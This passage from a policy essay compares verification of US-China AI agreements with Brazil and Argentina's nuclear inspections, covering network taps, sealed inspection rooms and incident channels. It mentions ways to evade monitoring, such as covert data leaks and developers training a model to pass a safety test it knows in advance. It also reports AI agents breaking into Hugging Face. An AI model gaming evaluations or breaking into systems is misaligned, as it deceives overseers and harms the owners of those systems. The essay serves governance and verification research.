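Cankaya goes further and advises researchers to put much less effort into developing chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts an inspector could find. Nuclear scientists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in an arms-control agreement could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore proposes monitoring the cables instead,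 which can also work with existing chips. This seems the better choice for an agreement that rivals need soon. The drawback is that people have to guard the buildings and cables, which would be less necessary if chips were secure enough to report their own activity.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Brazil worried that inspectors at Resende might learn something from a glimpse of its centrifuges. An AI company could lose much more at once, because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. The company's data centre also holds customers' private data and perhaps military work.

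Harack argues that inspection by software can reveal less than inspection by a person. Both sides can read a program before it runs and check that it reports only the agreed result, while nobody can make a human inspector forget what he saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic demonstrated the idea by inspecting code together and running it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to the others. The participants were cooperating, however, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the method would survive an attack by a hostile state.

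Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. And if developers knew the questions in advance, they could train the model to pass the test without making it any safer.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where programs could compare one side's records with the other's tests and release only the result. Cankaya prefers a sealed room inside each monitored data centre, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. This avoids the risk of interception in transit but creates many more rooms to guard.

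Cankaya's sealed room would contain at least three small groups of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspecting side trusts and one from a third party. All three would do the same check, and no result would leave unless they agreed. The outgoing signal would pass through a glass splitter, so both sides would see the same message. The operator would also receive and resend it to remove any information hidden in its timing or light. Another splitter would return a copy to the inspecting side, so it could check that the operator had not changed the message. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones, which each could examine under a microscope.

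The room could still leak a little. The inspecting side could program its computer to give a wrong answer, and the resulting failure would pass that side one bit of information. Cankaya would therefore limit how many failures the two sides tolerate before they investigate. American nuclear laboratories set a precedent for releasing so little information when they built devices that measured a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it had passed.

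### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Computation leaves no physical residue. Uranium dust from an enrichment plant can reveal what the operator made there months earlier, but a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as any other. Baker concedes that AI has no obvious equivalent to swabbing surfaces for particles. Short-notice visits are also less useful, because an operator can stop a program and erase its files long before inspectors arrive.

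Hashes made while the work is in progress are the nearest substitute, since they create a trace that the operator cannot later change. But they exist only where someone has installed a tap, so they reveal nothing about a secret site. An operator might also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could cut such leaks to less than a few thousand bits a second, though not to zero, and argues that this would make large-scale cheating impractical. Nobody has yet tested that on a working system. People also remember what they did, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work for many kinds of rule.

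Trained models are also easy to copy. Producing twice as much enriched uranium takes twice the enrichment work, but a developer can train a model once and copy its weights any number of times. Someone who stole the weights would not need a training run, so a chip balance designed to prevent such runs would not detect the theft. It would also miss models that a country had trained before the agreement and not declared.

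People who think verification is feasible reply that inspectors can still watch the chips, since a copied model is useless without chips to run it. But running one copy usually takes far fewer chips than training the model, so this protection is limited. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres well enough to keep the weights inside, and having inspectors watch those centres closely. They admit it would be difficult to know about every running copy of a model. Inspectors at data centres could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

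The hardest difference to deal with is that permitted and forbidden AI work use the same chips. Enrichment plants pose a milder form of this problem, because inspectors can test the uranium that comes out to see what the operator made. Inspectors of AI development would have to find out what the chips computed.

One reply is to make the chips unsuitable for the forbidden work. Large training runs need groups of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering requests sends out only short text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Each group could answer requests but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. They think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The design would help much less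 if the rules also covered inference or further training of a finished model, and they think future agreements may need to cover both. It would not stop someone from using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

Network taps and re-running would cover more kinds of rules, but they are further from ready. Cankaya lists several missing parts, including a tamper-resistant device to remove hidden messages from network traffic. Training is harder to monitor than inference because much more data moves between chips, and engineers do not yet know whether taps can handle it cheaply at scale. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth as much as the equipment it monitors.

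Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. They also saw distributed training, in which scattered data centres work on one model, as a growing difficulty. If it becomes efficient, inspectors may have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will become efficient and that algorithms will improve quickly. On those assumptions, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI weapons even then.

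These assessments are less independent than they look, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report and both Scher and Baker commented on Cankaya's draft. Baker is optimistic only if engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments start with a limited system that they can strengthen later. Baker notes that the IAEA's inspections expanded this way, from research reactors to all of a country's declared plants and then, after Iraq, to a search for secret ones. That took about forty years, during which the quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changed.

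## Which AI rivals could accept inspecting each other?

When Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other, they had settled their river dispute, neither expected the other to attack, and Brazil's president could overrule his armed services. Each also owned plants that no foreign supplier controlled, and these were the plants that mutual inspection newly opened. Two AI rivals would also need something to inspect that no foreign supplier controlled, or their inspectors would mostly repeat the checks made by the country that sold them the chips.

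### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The closest match to Brazil and Argentina among regional rivals is probably Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed one company in each country, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Both had to accept American security and reporting requirements. The Emirates are further ahead in building, with G42 constructing a one-gigawatt data centre that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, has planned large sites with American partners.

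The United Arab Emirates trained the Falcon family of models in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia trained the Arabic-language model ALLaM. Anyone can download Falcon, so Saudi engineers can test it without visiting the laboratory that made it.

If Saudi inspectors went to Abu Dhabi to count chips, they would mainly find chips that Washington had licensed and that G42 already had to account for. This resembles the partial safeguards of the 1970s. But the American conditions are meant above all to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Saudi Arabia might care more about whether the Emirates use AI to spy on it or to guide drones, and it could only learn that by looking inside the Emirati security services.

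Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have reasons to distrust each other. In December 2025 a Saudi-led coalition bombed a shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla that it linked to the Emirates. A war between them is still unlikely, and in this respect they resemble Brazil and Argentina more than the United States and China do.

American policy could give the two Gulf countries more to inspect. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying, without giving details, that the United States will not let its companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this in the Gulf, both countries would have to build and run their own sites, perhaps with Chinese chips, and American oversight would shrink. After 1978, the American ban on nuclear exports similarly led Brazil and Argentina to speed up their own enrichment work.

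### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea own more of their AI industry. South Korea's government and four of its largest companies agreed in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, and Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies that buy them. Naver and LG have trained Korean models, and NTT and Preferred Networks have trained Japanese ones. Domestic firms run many of the data centres, alongside American cloud companies. Because they are close American allies, both countries have been able to buy advanced chips without the licences that Gulf buyers need, so the supplier checks less.

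Inspectors from either country would therefore have something to inspect, but neither government has much reason to send them. Both depend on the United States for defence. Their quarrels are about Japan's colonial rule, a group of small islands, and trade. Neither seems to fear that the other's language models will become a military threat.

Japan and South Korea have already faced a small version of the problem. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and questioned whether South Korea controlled sensitive exports properly. It lifted the restrictions in 2023, after officials from both countries had reviewed South Korea's control system together. Their experience with export records would help if they ever wanted to verify something about AI, but they don't need to at present.

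Brazil and Argentina are an even weaker candidate, despite their experience, because neither trains leading models or makes advanced chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an American rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. American officials would thus review any licensed chips before an Argentine inspector saw them in a Brazilian data centre.

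### The United States and China

The United States and China both have plenty to inspect, since American companies design the leading AI chips and China is building its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending export controls, said China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, also sees an American lead, but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Brazil also believed it could catch up with Argentina in 1985, when it put off Argentina's proposal for mutual guarantees.

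American and Chinese officials first met specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. No second official meeting followed for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

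Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

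The two governments had promised another exchange by November. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected them to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always be involved in major military actions, and Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI.

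Little is public about either result. The military understanding appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Nobody has published the content of the guardrails. By the end of November, neither government had announced any discussion of mutual inspection. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

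The American rule on chip shipments to Brazil and Southeast Asia took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. China objected and threatened countermeasures. Because the first AI session was part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could easily interrupt the AI dialogue too, much as the dam dispute held up nuclear talks between Brazil and Argentina in the 1970s.

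The table applies the conditions that seem to have mattered in South America to the three pairs.

| Condition | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Japan and South Korea | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dispute settled | No | Partly | No, with Taiwan and chip controls both open |
| Little fear of attack | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Leaders able to overrule opponents at home | Largely | In part | Xi probably, Trump in part |
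| Facilities outside a supplier's control | Few | Some | Many |
| A strong reason to check on the other | Not at present | No | Yes |

The rivals that could most safely inspect each other's AI data centres have little reason to. The United States and China have the strongest reason, but inspection would be most dangerous for them, because an inspector from either country might learn which machines the other's armed forces depend on and how to disable them. Brazil and Argentina faced little of this risk.

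The United States and China do share Brazil and Argentina's dislike of outside control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That month China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-sponsored text that discourages new rules specific to AI, though China has also proposed its own world AI organisation. That dislike helped lead Brazil and Argentina to choose a two-country system, but foreign suppliers were also pressing them to accept some kind of inspection. Nobody can put similar pressure on the United States or China.

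### Would they need an agency?

Two countries that verify an agreement usually inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification arrangements in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 (95%) arrangements in two-country agreements, but in only 53% of the 38 in agreements with more members. An international body carried out the rest.

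The figures need some caution because the study grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and counts arrangements, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection counts ten times as much as a treaty with one. The detailed missile treaties between Washington and Moscow probably account for much of the 95%. That makes the figure more relevant to the United States and China, since those treaties were also between hostile nuclear powers.

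Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same data in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and describe how far direct inspection could go. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left through the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries did this without a joint agency, although their diplomats met in a commission to discuss disputes.

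Neither article mentions ABACC, and it does not fit neatly into their categories. Like an international inspectorate, it was created by a treaty, but citizens of each country inspect the other, as in direct inspection. Its secretariat chooses the inspectors for each mission, keeps the records and judges the results.

For AI rivals, the most useful part of this arrangement would be having a joint secretariat judge the evidence. Both sides can see whether a missile at a factory gate is permitted or banned, but evidence from a data centre would be more ambiguous. Re-running samples of recorded work might produce several false alarms a day. If an American official took each one to the Chinese foreign ministry, people on both sides would soon lose patience or start ignoring the alarms. A joint secretariat could trace most of them to software faults and pass on to the two governments only the few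 it could not explain.

An agency can also update its procedures. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If the American and Chinese governments had to renegotiate a treaty each time, the rules would always be out of date. ABACC's Commission can revise most of its rules without renegotiating a treaty. In an AI agreement, the two governments could set the purpose and the rights of access in the treaty and let a commission set the limit on training runs. The commission would probably deadlock whenever a new limit favoured one side, a problem ABACC has seldom faced.

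Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states rarely demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, and they propose that unusual readings should trigger one automatically. Between AI rivals, the suspect would itself be a great power. An automatic trigger would also spare each president from accusing the other in public, though either could still refuse to let inspectors in.

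### The firms in between

Brazil and Argentina could open their nuclear plants to each other because government bodies owned and ran nearly all of them. An American president who promised China access to a leading AI laboratory would be promising access to a private company's property, including its customers' data.

Private companies can be subject to inspection. Hercules, for example, owned the Utah plant where Soviet inspectors lived. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. The Senate also insisted that samples stay in the country. But Hercules was a defence contractor whose main customer, the US government, had signed the treaty that allowed the Soviet inspections. And a chemical company, unlike an AI company, would not risk losing its whole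 product if an inspector copied a file.

Washington has so far asked little of its own AI companies. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for voluntary cybersecurity reviews of new models before release. For the talks with China, Washington floated the idea that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information about AI-led cyberattacks, according to a source cited in the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). According to the same report, Chinese officials worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. Their concern is reasonable, because a government can hardly promise a rival that its companies are keeping to a limit if it has no right to check them itself.

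Brazil and Argentina did not have this gap, because each had a national nuclear authority. Chennery and colleagues therefore recommend that governments begin by overseeing their own laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Probably the strongest argument for starting with domestic oversight is that it makes sense even if no agreement with China ever follows.

Inspectors would be harder to recruit for AI than for nuclear sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. ABACC avoids this problem by borrowing specialists from industry for about ten days a year. If an AI agency did the same, engineers from one country's laboratories would inspect their direct competitors in the other. They would be the people best able to recognise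 a forbidden training run and to profit from what they saw, so a confidentiality rule like ABACC's would not reassure either side.

### Starting where the 1980s started

People who favor starting with small steps can cite Brazil and Argentina, which exchanged promises, letters and visits for years before anyone measured uranium. In 1986 they agreed to report nuclear accidents to each other, which is close to the purpose of the US-China incident channel.

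Such a channel would already have been useful. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt American notice would help them decide, and if it included enough technical detail, they could check it against the hospital's own logs instead of taking it on trust.

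Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for this to work, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Other experts would start with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, or send any incident involving nuclear command systems straight to the two leaders. These are modest tasks for technical staff, and they would force each side to write definitions that the other could understand. Brazil and Argentina had to do the same for their nuclear material accounts before anyone could inspect them.

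An American team might then tour a Chinese data centre that the hosts had chosen, and a Chinese team might tour an American one. Like the presidents' tours of the 1980s, such visits would verify almost nothing, but they could make each side's officers less afraid of letting foreigners in.

Joint technical work seems the most promising of the three. The United States licenses Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China, and engineers are already testing two inspection methods, network taps and re-running, on H200s. Engineers from both countries could therefore try these methods on the same commercial chip, with a harmless model, and publish how they managed to cheat. Neither government would have to open a working site or promise to use the result. In South America, the common accounting rules took about a year to draft, while most of the delay came from politics. If the technical work were already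 done, two governments that changed their minds about inspection could act much sooner.

The objection is that this would take too long. Brazil and Argentina decided to inspect each other ten years after their first nuclear agreement. Even counting from the 1986 accident agreement, inspectors took six years to start work. If the United States and China also took six years, starting in September 2026, inspections would begin in 2032. If a new generation of AI arrives every 6 to 24 months, between 3 and 12 generations would come first. The South American rivals could wait because neither had a plant that could make bomb material quickly. AI rivals may not have that long, because a company can finish a large training run in a few months.

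Small steps could also become a substitute for control. A president who has announced a hotline and a handshake on "guardrails" can tell worried voters that something is being done while both countries carry on racing. The Geneva meeting led to nothing further for two years. McGuire suspects that even September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, an incident channel is still worth having, but it is not a reason to expect inspectors.

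The South American record supports some of this criticism. Visits turned into inspections only after both countries had new presidents. But those presidents inherited a joint committee that met every 120 days, while the American and Chinese dialogue has no comparable schedule, only a promise of regular exchanges. The dialogue's value will depend a good deal on whether technical staff keep meeting when the two presidents quarrel over chips or Taiwan.
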